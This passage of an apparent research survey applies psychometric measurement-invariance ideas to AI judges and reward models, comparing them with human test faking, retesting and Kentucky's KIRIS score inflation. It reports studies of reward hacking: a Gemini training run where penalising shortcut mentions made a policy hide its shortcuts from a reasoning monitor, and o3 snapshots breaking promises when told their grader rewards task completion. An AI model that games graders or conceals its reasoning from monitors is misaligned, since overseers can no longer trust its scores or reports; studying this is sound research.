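A more recent experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor's *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), found a much more stable evaluator. Its judge, a model with 26 billion parameters, reads a problem and a response and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. The researchers adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labeled answers from other models, then froze the judge. Next they trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on school competition mathematics for 100 steps of 256 responses each, or 25,600 responses in total. The judge never saw the answer key, but the researchers checked every response against it.

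A judge is calibrated if its ratings match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 are correct. If calibration holds throughout training, the reward has prediction invariance with respect to correctness. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, so the judge rated answers slightly too low on average and did not become more lenient as the policy changed. When the researchers grouped responses by rating, ratings differed from accuracy by an average of 0.074. On a separate set of problems, the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the answer key and 72.8% for one trained on random rewards.

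The judge's estimates were less accurate when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on the 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly failed. The judge was overconfident on these problems, with an average probability of 0.28 when the true accuracy was 0.17. Yet the share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout training. Unlike in Wen and colleagues' study with human evaluators, training didn't teach the policy to get a larger share of its wrong answers accepted.

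The share of correct answers in each set can explain the direction of both gaps. In the data used to adjust the judge, 36% of the answers were correct. If a rating of 0.5 was calibrated there, it was 1.78 times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one. If that ratio stays the same, an answer rated 0.5 has a 27% chance of being correct in a set where 17% of answers are correct, and an 81% chance in a set where 70% are. An unchanged judge's ratings should therefore be too high on the hard problems and too low on the full set, where the policy did much better than 36%. This is again Millsap's conflict between measurement invariance and prediction invariance.

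The mix of problems may not explain everything, because answers to hard problems may also be harder to judge. A randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 96% of the time on the full set, but only 89% of the time on the hard problems. However, removing the easy problems would lower this figure even if the judge stayed the same. In the full set, easy problems had mostly correct answers and hard problems had mostly wrong ones, so a judge could separate correct answers from wrong ones partly by recognizing which problems were hard.

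The main result may not hold for more capable policies or longer training. The judge was about fifteen times the size of the policy and could probably solve many of the problems itself. A policy as capable as its judge might make mistakes that the judge can't detect. The training was also short. Bai and colleagues' two reward models diverged only after about 150,000 samples, six times as many as this run produced, though the two setups are too different for an exact comparison. An ordinary language model judge, which Agnihotri and Kapoor tested as a control, didn't become more lenient either. Its average reward stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below the true accuracy. Since even this weaker judge held up, the run probably applied too little selection pressure to show how much the better judge can withstand.

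Mathematics with checkable answers is also a favorable case. A final answer is either right or wrong, so a policy can't earn deserved partial credit for tone and then undeserved credit for padding. The same judge was much less reliable on code, which it read without running. Only 74% of the programs it originally rated above 0.9 were correct. Helpfulness has no answer key, so nobody could have measured the gap over 25,600 responses this way.

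### Adapting the reward model without new labels

Bai and colleagues also tested whether training the reward model on newer responses helps. They used two datasets of equal size. One contained comparisons from the initial models, and the other was split evenly among comparisons from the initial models, best-of-n sampling and trained policies. People clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. But new labels are expensive. Ackermann and colleagues' off-policy correction reweights old comparisons instead, but it needs an impractical number of them once the policy has moved far.

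Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, tried to adapt the reward model using new responses that nobody had labeled. They gave it a second output, called a critic, which learns to tell old responses from new ones. The rest of the network learns to predict people's preferences on the old comparisons while making its internal representations of the two sets so similar that the critic fails. They also proved a bound:

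error on new responses ≤ error on old responses + (K/2)·W

Here K limits how quickly the reward can change between similar responses. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the old responses must move to become the new ones.

In one experiment, Wu and Choudhury repeated this adaptation after every round of PPO. The prompts were questions that might sound harmful, and the true reward depended on whether the policy correctly complied or refused. On average over three runs, the policy improved faster and did better on unseen prompts than it did with a fixed reward model. They didn't report the reward model's accuracy on each round's responses, so this is indirect evidence that the adapted model measured those responses better.

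A domain-invariant reward model may lack measurement invariance, because the critic pushes the two sets of representations towards the same overall distribution even if the responses differ in quality. Suppose half of the old responses were right and training has raised the share to 80%. If the representations matched perfectly, at least 30% of the new responses would be right but have the same representations as old wrong ones. The method is therefore safest when the style or language of the responses has changed but their quality hasn't, whereas developers hope that training will improve quality. Wu and Choudhury mention a related danger, that the network may match the wrong groups, for example by treating fruit in one task as equivalent to vegetables in another. The better results with PPO suggest that neither problem was severe in their experiment.

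### When the indicator is under pressure

Developers also use a model's written reasoning as an indicator. If a policy's reasoning includes a plan to make a program pass its tests without solving the task, a monitor can count that as a shortcut. The count is useful as long as mentions of shortcuts correlate with actual shortcuts.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2%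 at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

In psychometric terms, the indicator's relation to the construct changed. The chance that the reasoning mentioned a given shortcut fell from 89% to 64%. If the number of shortcuts rose from 100 to 126, the same 26% increase as in the associated features, the number mentioned would still fall from 89 to about 80. A developer who counted only mentions would report progress. Google could detect the change because it had a second indicator, in the solutions themselves, that the penalty on reasoning didn't directly affect.

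In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning alone caused the change, although one pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. In principle, the change could also have come from the policy moving from kinds of shortcut it usually mentioned to kinds it usually didn't. Comparing mention rates within each kind of shortcut would settle that.

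Training against an evaluator can also change how a policy behaves when it has information about how the evaluator works. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's output, which may or may not be a reward model.

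When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that follows its developers' intentions. To tell the two apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

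| Snapshot | Promise broken, grader said to reward finishing | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar but weaker trend appeared across 14 coding evaluations when the documents were about harmless style choices, such as the type of quotation marks. Behavior became more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences, while comparisons between users and developers changed little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The documents may also have had side effects. On the early snapshot, both sets made broken promises rarer, perhaps because both discussed honesty.

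Højmark and colleagues studied a mechanism that could make a grader's scores less accurate, but they didn't measure whether this happened to any grader. A policy that acts on information about its grader can directly target an error that random variation would seldom find. Such a policy can also make accuracy harder to track during training. When the documents said that the grader rewards honesty, the late snapshot broke its promise 9% of the time and the early one 24%. A developer who tested both snapshots only under that condition would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

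## Psychometric studies of AI judges and reward models

Researchers have recently begun to apply psychometric methods to AI evaluators. Most of these studies examine a judge or reward model on a fixed set of responses that were neither selected for high scores from it nor generated by a model trained to get them. They provide little direct evidence on whether a score keeps its meaning under optimization, but they show which statistics a developer could rely on to find out.

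### One judge, four wordings

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, asked whether a judge's ratings stay stable when its instructions change in trivial ways. They made three variants of each rating prompt, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. Seven language models rated texts and images using all four versions of each prompt.

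The researchers treated each wording as a test item and each rated text as an examinee. They fitted a graded response model, which extends the item-response formula for yes-or-no lines to ratings with several levels:

P(rating of at least k | z) = 1 / [1 + exp(−a_p(z − b_pk))]

Here z is the quality of the text, which is the same for every wording p. Each wording has its own discrimination a_p and thresholds b_pk. The threshold b_pk is the quality at which a text has an even chance of being rated k or higher.

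They calculated marginal reliability from this fit, which is the variance of the texts' estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. They regarded values above 0.7 as acceptable, and took a low value to suggest that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". No model met both this standard and their standard for stability across wordings on every criterion. Image judges were especially sensitive to wording, but their reliabilities were between 0.80 and 0.96.

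The study's results suggest that low reliability can come from the rating scale or the responses being rated, as well as from the judge. All seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether dialogue responses were understandable, but most were above 0.7 on other criteria for the same dialogues, such as coherence. Understandability had only two rating levels, and if nearly every response was understandable, the judges had little to distinguish. For three other criteria, switching from a three-point to a five-point scale raised every judge's reliability to at least 0.90.

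High reliability in this design means only that a judge gives consistent scores. If a judge overrates padding under all four wordings, the estimated quality z will partly reflect padding, as happened with the four reward models that shared a bias towards length.

### How the choice of responses sets reliability

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) objects to treating such a reliability as a property of the judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten facts, and each answer contained a random subset of them. Zhu often replaced a missing fact with a decoy, a sentence on the same subtopic that claimed something else. Zhu therefore knew the correct verdict on every fact in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each fact as present or absent. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.7% of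 those verdicts were wrong.

Zhu then calculated KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for pass-or-fail items:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) · [1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s²]

K is the number of lines, p_j is the share of answers that pass line j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The sum is the variance the totals would have if the lines were unrelated, so KR-20 is high when answers that pass one line tend to pass the others.

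KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would have seemed just as unreliable, because knowing that an answer contained one fact did little to predict which others it contained. The two values are so close partly by coincidence. Independent errors at the judge's rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge tended to make several errors on the same answer, which made its verdicts more consistent with each other.

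In a simulation, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.7% and varied how much the answers differed in completeness. When every answer had the same chance of including each fact, KR-20 averaged 0.01. When that chance ranged from 10% to 90% across answers, KR-20 averaged 0.68. A judge with a 20% error rate could match the KR-20 of one with a 10% error rate, at about 0.45, if the answers it graded varied more.

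This is range restriction, and it also affects the marginal reliability that Choi and colleagues used. Varying the prompt does reveal something about the judge, as Zhu acknowledges, but whether the result exceeds 0.7 still depends on the texts. Zhu's experiment involved one judge and, after exclusions, 13 questions, but the objection is arithmetic and holds for any judge.

Selection changes how much responses vary in quality, so it can also change the reliability of their scores. In the running example, quality has a variance of 0.60 among the reference policy's responses to a prompt and 0.35 among best-of-16 winners. Suppose a judge that played no part in the selection scores these responses with independent error of variance 0.20.

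| Responses scored | Variance of quality | Variance of judge's error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Best-of-16 winners | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Best-of-1,000 winners | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

A developer who used the 0.7 cut-off would accept this judge before selection and reject it afterwards, although the judge hasn't changed. KR-20 can also rise while the judge gets worse. This can happen if a policy learns a trick that makes the judge mis-score many checklist lines at once, because the errors then cluster within responses.

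Zhu recommends reporting a judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates for each checklist line. In the experiment, the judge accepted 10.4% of missing facts and rejected 0.1% of those present. A change in these rates during optimization would show a loss of measurement invariance. Unlike KR-20, calculating these rates requires correct labels.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives a policy's responses similar rewards, however accurate the model is. The same reward model can therefore work well for one policy and poorly for another.

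### Agreement within prompts

A judge can agree with reference scores because it recognizes which prompts tend to get good responses, even if it can't tell which response to a prompt is best. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference between these two abilities on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, each with a reference score treated as the truth. GPT-5 scored the responses from 0 to 100.

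The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the response the judge scored highest of the four achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. The judge picked the best response 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The within-prompt correlation matters for selection because best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. If a judge adds 20 points to every response to an easy prompt, the overall correlation may rise, but the winner for that prompt stays the same. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores came from differences between prompts. With those shares, the overall correlation would have been about 0.41 even if the within-prompt correlation had been zero.

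Landesberg also adjusted several judges' scores to match the reference scores more closely without changing how each judge ranked the responses. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but had almost no effect on the gain from selection, because the highest-scoring response stayed the same.

For normally distributed scores and quality, theory predicts that the share of the possible gain that selection achieves equals the within-prompt correlation, whatever the value of n. In the running example, both are 0.77. The results of Landesberg's comparison of five judges on 500 prompts are close to this prediction.

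| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

A statistic from unselected responses can forecast the result of mild selection quite well. Forecasting the result of heavy optimization is much harder. Selecting among four draws from one policy gives a KL divergence from that policy of at most 0.64 nats, and rare responses with very large errors would seldom appear in so few draws. Landesberg excludes repeated optimization from the study's scope.

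The results also depend on how much the responses differ in quality. When Landesberg kept the same judge but added a deliberately bad response for each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21% to 67%. In ordinary best-of-n, all the candidates come from one model and may be hard to tell apart. In a pilot with candidates of this kind, the selected responses achieved only 2% of the possible gain, despite an overall correlation of 0.70. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the estimate is very uncertain, but it is the closest to how developers use best-of-n.

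Part of the judge's weakness came from ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs tied. When Landesberg had it compare two responses directly, the share of the possible gain it captured rose from 21% to 61%, although some of the pairs included a deliberately bad response. Ties should matter less for reward models that return a continuous number.

### Reward models under altered inputs

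In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 reward models, including general language models that served as evaluators. They used pairs of responses with a known preference and altered the prompts in five ways, such as adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link. They altered the responses in five other ways, including synonyms, added length, Markdown formatting and translation.

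For each pair, the researchers calculated the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred response wins, before and after the change. They divided the average drop in this probability by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size. To test significance, they randomly flipped the signs of the drops many times and counted how often the resulting average was as large as the observed one.

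On chat prompts, 22 of the 26 models had a significant drop in confidence under at least one change. Translating the responses significantly reduced confidence in 22 models, but lengthening them did so in only four. The models were more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

Ordinary tests for differential item functioning must match responses on an imperfect measure of quality. This design avoids that problem by comparing each response with an altered version of itself. It works only if the alteration leaves quality unchanged, which is more plausible for adding an irrelevant link to the prompt than for lengthening the response.

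The test can't detect a bias that affects both responses in a pair equally. If translation into French lowered every reward by 3 points, the differences between rewards would stay the same, and so would the confidence. But a policy that could answer in either language would learn to avoid French. In psychometric terms, the test can miss a shift in the intercept.

Zang and colleagues also trained policies with ten of the reward models, five with small drops and five with large ones. For each reward model, they trained one policy on clean data and another on altered prompts and responses, then had GPT-5 compare the two. The policy trained on altered data tended to do worse relative to the clean one when the reward model's drop was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing reward models from the two extremes makes such a correlation stronger than it would be for ten typical ones. The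 experiment also didn't compare levels of optimization, so it doesn't show whether these drops predict when gold reward starts to fall.

### Separate dimensions of preference

A single reward may combine several attributes. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined which ones a reward model represents internally. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They froze the reward model and, for each attribute, trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from the internal representation that the model converts into a reward.

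No reward model ranked high on all six attributes. The classifier for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B was right 91% of the time on harmlessness and 73% on correctness in the easier version of the benchmark, which has two labels per attribute. The classifier for RM-Mistral-7B was right 67% and 75% of the time, respectively. Two reward models can therefore differ greatly on one part of what developers mean by quality and hardly at all on another.

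These figures show what information is available to the reward, but not how that information affects it. A reward model that represents verbosity accurately might raise the scores of long answers, lower them or leave them unchanged. In the earlier equation, the classifier would detect the excess length L but not its weight of 0.6.

Huo and colleagues also used the representations during PPO training. They skipped any response whose representation was far from those of the labeled responses, assuming its reward was less trustworthy. In one run, the resulting policy beat the starting policy 62.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of responses at random. This fits the idea that rewards are less accurate on unfamiliar responses, though the researchers didn't measure how accurate the rewards were for the responses they skipped.

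### Human questionnaires given to language models

The clearest failures of invariance involving AI come from studies in which language models take the tests. Personality questionnaires often include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values, reports a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Scores on opposite statements correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in people, but at +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Response bias, such as a tendency to agree with anything, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in models' answers and 9% to 16% in people's.

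Average scores can hide this failure. A model that always chooses the same option scores near the middle of the scale once the analyst reverses the scoring of oppositely worded statements, and human averages are often near the middle too. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use this example to argue that similar averages are weak evidence of a shared trait.

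Perhaps the questionnaires fail because they measure traits that don't suit language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduced 300 new items about behaviors such as unnecessary refusals and disclaimers. The models' answers formed five factors, each with an internal consistency of at least 0.93. But high internal consistency again did not guarantee validity, since the models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behavior.

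Contreras also had AI judges rate the same behavior, and two results give reason for caution about using AI judges to supply gold labels. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The second difference is only just significant with 25 models, but it suggests that AI systems may agree with each other for reasons that human raters don't share.

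### Tests across n and checkpoints

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a reward model for multi-group invariance or DIF across values of n or training checkpoints. Related studies either compare other groups or use other methods to follow an evaluator through training.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tests HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, for differential item functioning (DIF), with language models as the examinees. It compares OpenAI models with Anthropic models, and closed models with open-weight ones, after matching them on ability. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimates how strictly each rater scores a set of summaries, adjusting for the summaries' quality, and uses separate statistical models for human and AI raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends DIF analysis for the annotators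 who supply preference data, because they may interpret a word like "helpfulness" differently.

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compares reward models' scores across eight demographic groups. Every reward model had significantly different average rewards for at least 23 of the 28 pairs of groups. But a difference in averages isn't evidence of DIF unless the responses are equally good.

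Some researchers have varied optimization pressure. Wolf and colleagues put proxy and gold rewards on a common scale and compared their full distributions every 300 training steps. This can reveal differences among high rewards that don't show up in averages. The comparison doesn't test invariance, because the two distributions can be identical even if the proxy gives its highest rewards to the wrong responses.

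*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to showing a change in what the score measures. Judges with a rubric preferred the trained policy's responses, while judges without one preferred the original model's. The gains were mostly on rubric lines that check whether something is present, such as those for completeness. If all the lines reflected one kind of quality and worked as before, an improvement should have raised scores on the other lines too. A DIF test could measure this discrepancy line by line, but the discrepancy might also mean that completeness is a separate construct on which the policy really improved.

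*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of this question. The researchers used an item-response model to turn pass-or-fail rubric verdicts into a reward. A network reads each rubric line and predicts its difficulty and discrimination, and they updated this network at every training step using verdicts on the policy's latest responses. The updated network predicted pass rates at the next step slightly better than a frozen one. For two rubric lines that the researchers picked out afterwards, estimated difficulty fell during training as pass rates rose.

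A fall in estimated difficulty might mean that the judge became more lenient or that the policy improved. The model can't distinguish these because it fixes mean quality at 0 throughout training. Suppose a line has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. In this model, 36% of responses pass. If mean quality then rises by 0.5 and the judge stays the same, 50% pass. With mean quality fixed at 0, the model can fit this increase only by lowering the line's estimated difficulty to 0.

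This does little harm to training, because Yazdani and colleagues used a method that compares only responses that the same policy gave to the same prompt. To test invariance, an analyst would instead have to let average quality change while keeping the difficulty of anchor lines fixed.

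## Human tests under coaching, faking and high stakes

Researchers in human testing have long compared a measure before and after people try to raise their scores on it, which reward modelers have yet to do. Psychologists have compared job applicants with people who had nothing to gain, and candidates' first attempts at a test with their second. Education researchers have studied schools that earned money for higher marks. Some of these studies also recorded whether the scores still predicted anything.

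### Job applicants and personality scales

Most people can guess which answers to a personality questionnaire an employer would like. In *The Big-5 in Personnel-Selection*, Schmit and Ryan (1993) compared job applicants with non-applicants on the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, which is designed to measure five broad traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the five-factor model fitted the non-applicants' answers but not the applicants', so the scale failed at the configural step. The result suggested an additional "ideal employee" factor. If applicants ask themselves how well each statement suits the job, their answers about unrelated traits will rise and fall together.

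Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2001), in *Effects of the Testing Situation on Item Responding*, used item response theory to compare applicants with non-applicants on another questionnaire, the Sixteen Personality Factor Questionnaire (16PF). They found differential functioning in both items and scales, and concluded that faking damages construct validity. They also split people by their scores on an impression-management scale, which is meant to catch exaggerated self-praise, and warned against studying faking that way. One likely problem is that an unusually considerate person can honestly score high on such a scale.

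By contrast, *Measurement equivalence between applicant and incumbent groups* (Robie, Zickar and Schmit, 2001) found little differential functioning on personality scales between applicants and incumbents (people who already had the job). *Personnel selection and the five-factor model* (Smith, Hanges and Dickson, 2001) re-examined the claim that the five-factor model does not fit applicants and found that it does.

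The choice of comparison group may explain some of this disagreement, since employees who take a test at work may also want to make a good impression. But even a perfect match between the groups wouldn't show that applicants answered honestly. If applicants exaggerate a trait by the same amount in every answer, they still pass every step of the invariance test, just as the four reward models that overrated padding equally did.

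Anglim and colleagues (2017) had a way around this. They gave the 200-item HEXACO personality inventory to 1,613 job applicants and 1,613 people in low-stakes research. Their bifactor model gives each item two loadings:

x = α + λ·(trait) + γ·(evaluation) + u

The evaluative factor affects items from every scale, and γ is large for statements that sound very good or very bad. Exaggeration therefore shifts answers to flattering statements the most, a pattern that a real difference in one trait would not produce. Applicants scored higher on several traits, by as much as 1.06 standard deviations on agreeableness, and the bifactor model explained about two thirds of the differences between the groups. Some applicants also took the inventory outside a job application, which helped the researchers attribute the differences to the situation rather than to the kind of person who applies.

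A developer could copy this design with a rubric whose items differ in how easily padding or confidence can satisfy them. If a policy gained mostly on the items most easily satisfied this way, regardless of topic, it would be reasonable to suspect that padding or confidence had swayed the graders.

### Biased items and accurate scales

Later studies help explain the disagreement but have not settled it. *Do Applicants and Incumbents Respond to Personality Item Similarly?* (LaHuis and O'Brien, 2011) compared 1,509 applicants with 1,568 incumbents on a version of the 16PF. It used an ideal point model, in which people agree most with statements close to their own level of a trait. A very orderly person may reject "my desk is fairly tidy" because it is too weak. LaHuis and O'Brien expected applicants at high trait levels to reject fewer such statements than incumbents. They found differential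 functioning in 50 of 90 items, but in the expected direction for only 11. Only 3 of the 12 whole scales showed a significant difference, presumably because many of the item biases cancelled out.

So a count of biased items can be alarming when the total score is nearly unaffected. The reverse also happens. In *Differential Functioning by High and Low Impression Management Groups*, 35 of 55 items on an applicant screening test functioned differently, and all of them favored the applicants who scored high on impression management. Removing biased items couldn't repair the scales, because the items in each affected scale were biased the same way. (Stark and colleagues' warning about groups defined by impression management applies to this result.)

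It also matters which measurement parameters change. Yang (2006), in *Effect of Applicant Faking on Measurement Properties of the Global Personality Inventory*, found that conscientiousness and extraversion had unequal intercepts and unique variances in applicants and incumbents. Social desirability affected answers in both groups but did not distort the loadings on the five traits. An analyst who tested only the loadings would have missed these differences. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, criticize the widespread belief that equal loadings are enough.

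The best evidence suggests that these failures of invariance did employers little harm. *Personality Test Validation Research*, a doctoral dissertation, combined earlier studies of how well personality scores predict job performance. The scores generally predicted performance about as well for applicants as for incumbents, and for some traits they predicted it better for applicants. Correlations between the traits also hardly differed between the two groups.

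This is not very surprising, because applicants' ranking stays the same if they all exaggerate equally. An employer who picks the highest scorers will still choose the same people, but one who compares applicants with current staff will overrate the applicants.

### Taking the test again

Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007), in *Retesting in selection*, cite estimates that 25% to 50% of applicants in some settings retake cognitive ability tests. In their meta-analysis, practice raised scores by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, and gains were larger when candidates also received coaching or retook the identical test form.

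When someone scores higher on a second attempt at a test, the second score can be the more accurate one. In *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings*, Lievens, Buyse and Sackett (2005) studied Belgium's medical school admission exam. Candidates who retook it gained between a third and half of a standard deviation, depending on the test. On the knowledge test, the second score predicted academic performance better than the first. But candidates who passed on their second attempt did worse at medical school than candidates who got the same score on their first.

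The second result would occur even without any coaching, memorizing or bias in the test. In the running example, ability has a variance of 0.6 and error has a variance of 0.4. A candidate who scores 1 on the first attempt has an expected ability of 0.6. A candidate who scores 0 and then 1 has an expected ability of 0.375, because the first score is still evidence of ability. Prediction invariance therefore fails between the two groups.

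In *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007) analyzed the scores of 941 candidates in a high-stakes setting. They compared the same candidates' first and second scores, as well as groups of candidates at the same sitting. They found no measurement bias at the first sitting, but both measurement and predictive bias at the retest. The factor behind the second scores reflected general mental ability less and memory more, and the test no longer predicted the outside criterion.

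Of the human studies here, this is the clearest case of invariance analysis detecting lost validity. People who retake an exam have usually done badly the first time, so range restriction may explain some of the drop in prediction, but it wouldn't easily explain why the scores became more closely related to memory.

The study gives much less reason for optimism about forecasting. Results from the first sitting did not indicate what would happen at the second, even though the same candidates took the same test. An examiner who checked invariance only at the first sitting would have approved the test.

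It also matters how candidates can raise their scores. Studying for a knowledge test increases the knowledge it is meant to measure, but remembering the answers to a reasoning test raises the score without improving reasoning ability. Preparation for ability tests can still be harmless. *Measurement and structural invariance of cognitive ability tests after computer-based training* found that free training software people used before such tests left the tests' measurement properties unchanged. The software may have taught users how the tests worked without giving them any answers to remember.

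### Scores that rose without a campaign

Average intelligence test scores rose for much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. No one selected or trained whole generations for these scores, so the effect shows whether a measure can drift when nobody is trying to raise it.

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, used multi-group factor analysis to compare earlier and later cohorts on five tests. Their original data were Dutch and covered an adult intelligence scale (1967–1999), a set of aptitude tests (1984–1995) and a children's test (1982–1993). They also reanalyzed two published datasets. Invariance did not hold across cohorts. Some subtests, but not all, showed uniform bias, meaning that people in one cohort scored higher than equally able people in the other, by the same amount at every level of ability.

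The analysis could detect this bias because it was uneven across subtests. The rise in scores can't be attributed entirely to the abilities that the tests are supposed to measure, though those abilities may still have improved. This gives developers another reason to train a control policy.

Experimenters can also apply the pressure themselves. Stereotype threat is the idea that people perform worse when reminded of a negative stereotype about their group. *Stereotype threat and group differences in test performance* (2005) reanalyzed three experiments that varied this threat and found measurement bias in intelligence and mathematics tests. The threat lowered scores. Because the experimenters controlled it, the result is good evidence that factor analysis can detect a bias whose cause is known, as it did with the videos that taught people the rules of figural matrices.

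### Kentucky's schools and the audit test

In the 1990s Kentucky tested pupils with the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). FairTest, which campaigns against high-stakes testing, reports in *Kentucky's Assessment Program* that schools with large gains received money, while schools whose scores fell or repeatedly failed to rise faced sanctions that could end in a state takeover. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools.

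In *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), a study for the research organization RAND, Koretz and Barron examined how much of the improvement was real learning and how much was score inflation. They compared gains on KIRIS with gains on tests that carried no rewards for schools, mainly the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils. The KIRIS gains were much larger. A Hoover Institution report describes the same contrast over the decade. Kentucky's average on the ACT, a college admission test, stayed flat, and its NAEP scores rose only slightly in most categories.

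Education researchers call a comparison test of this kind an audit test, and it corresponds to a reward model that was not used for selection. Schools had a reason to raise KIRIS scores by any method, but practice on KIRIS-style questions would raise NAEP scores only if students also learned the subject from it. If the two tests' errors are independent, the NAEP gain estimates the real improvement, and the rest of the KIRIS gain is inflation.

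This estimate of inflation can be too high or too low. Suppose 70% of the marks on a state test come from topics that the audit test also covers, and 30% from topics that only the state curriculum includes. If pupils' success rate truly rises by 5 points on the shared topics and by 20 on the others, the state test rises by 9.5 points and the audit test by 5. The 4.5-point gap looks like inflation, even though the pupils learned the extra material. If both tests are multiple-choice, a lesson on eliminating implausible options raises both scores and hides some of the inflation. Similarly, a held-out reward model trained on similar preferences mainly risks understating inflation, while a gold label from a different source, such as a set of software tests, may overstate it.

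Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, surveyed Kentucky educators, who credited their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. The survey appeared two years before the audit study and correctly suggested that scores were inflated, though it couldn't measure the inflation. A developer can get similar early evidence by reading what a policy has started to write.

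If preparation had raised scores on every KIRIS question equally, an invariance test on KIRIS alone might have missed the inflation. The audit caught the inflation because it used different questions that nobody had a reason to prepare pupils for.

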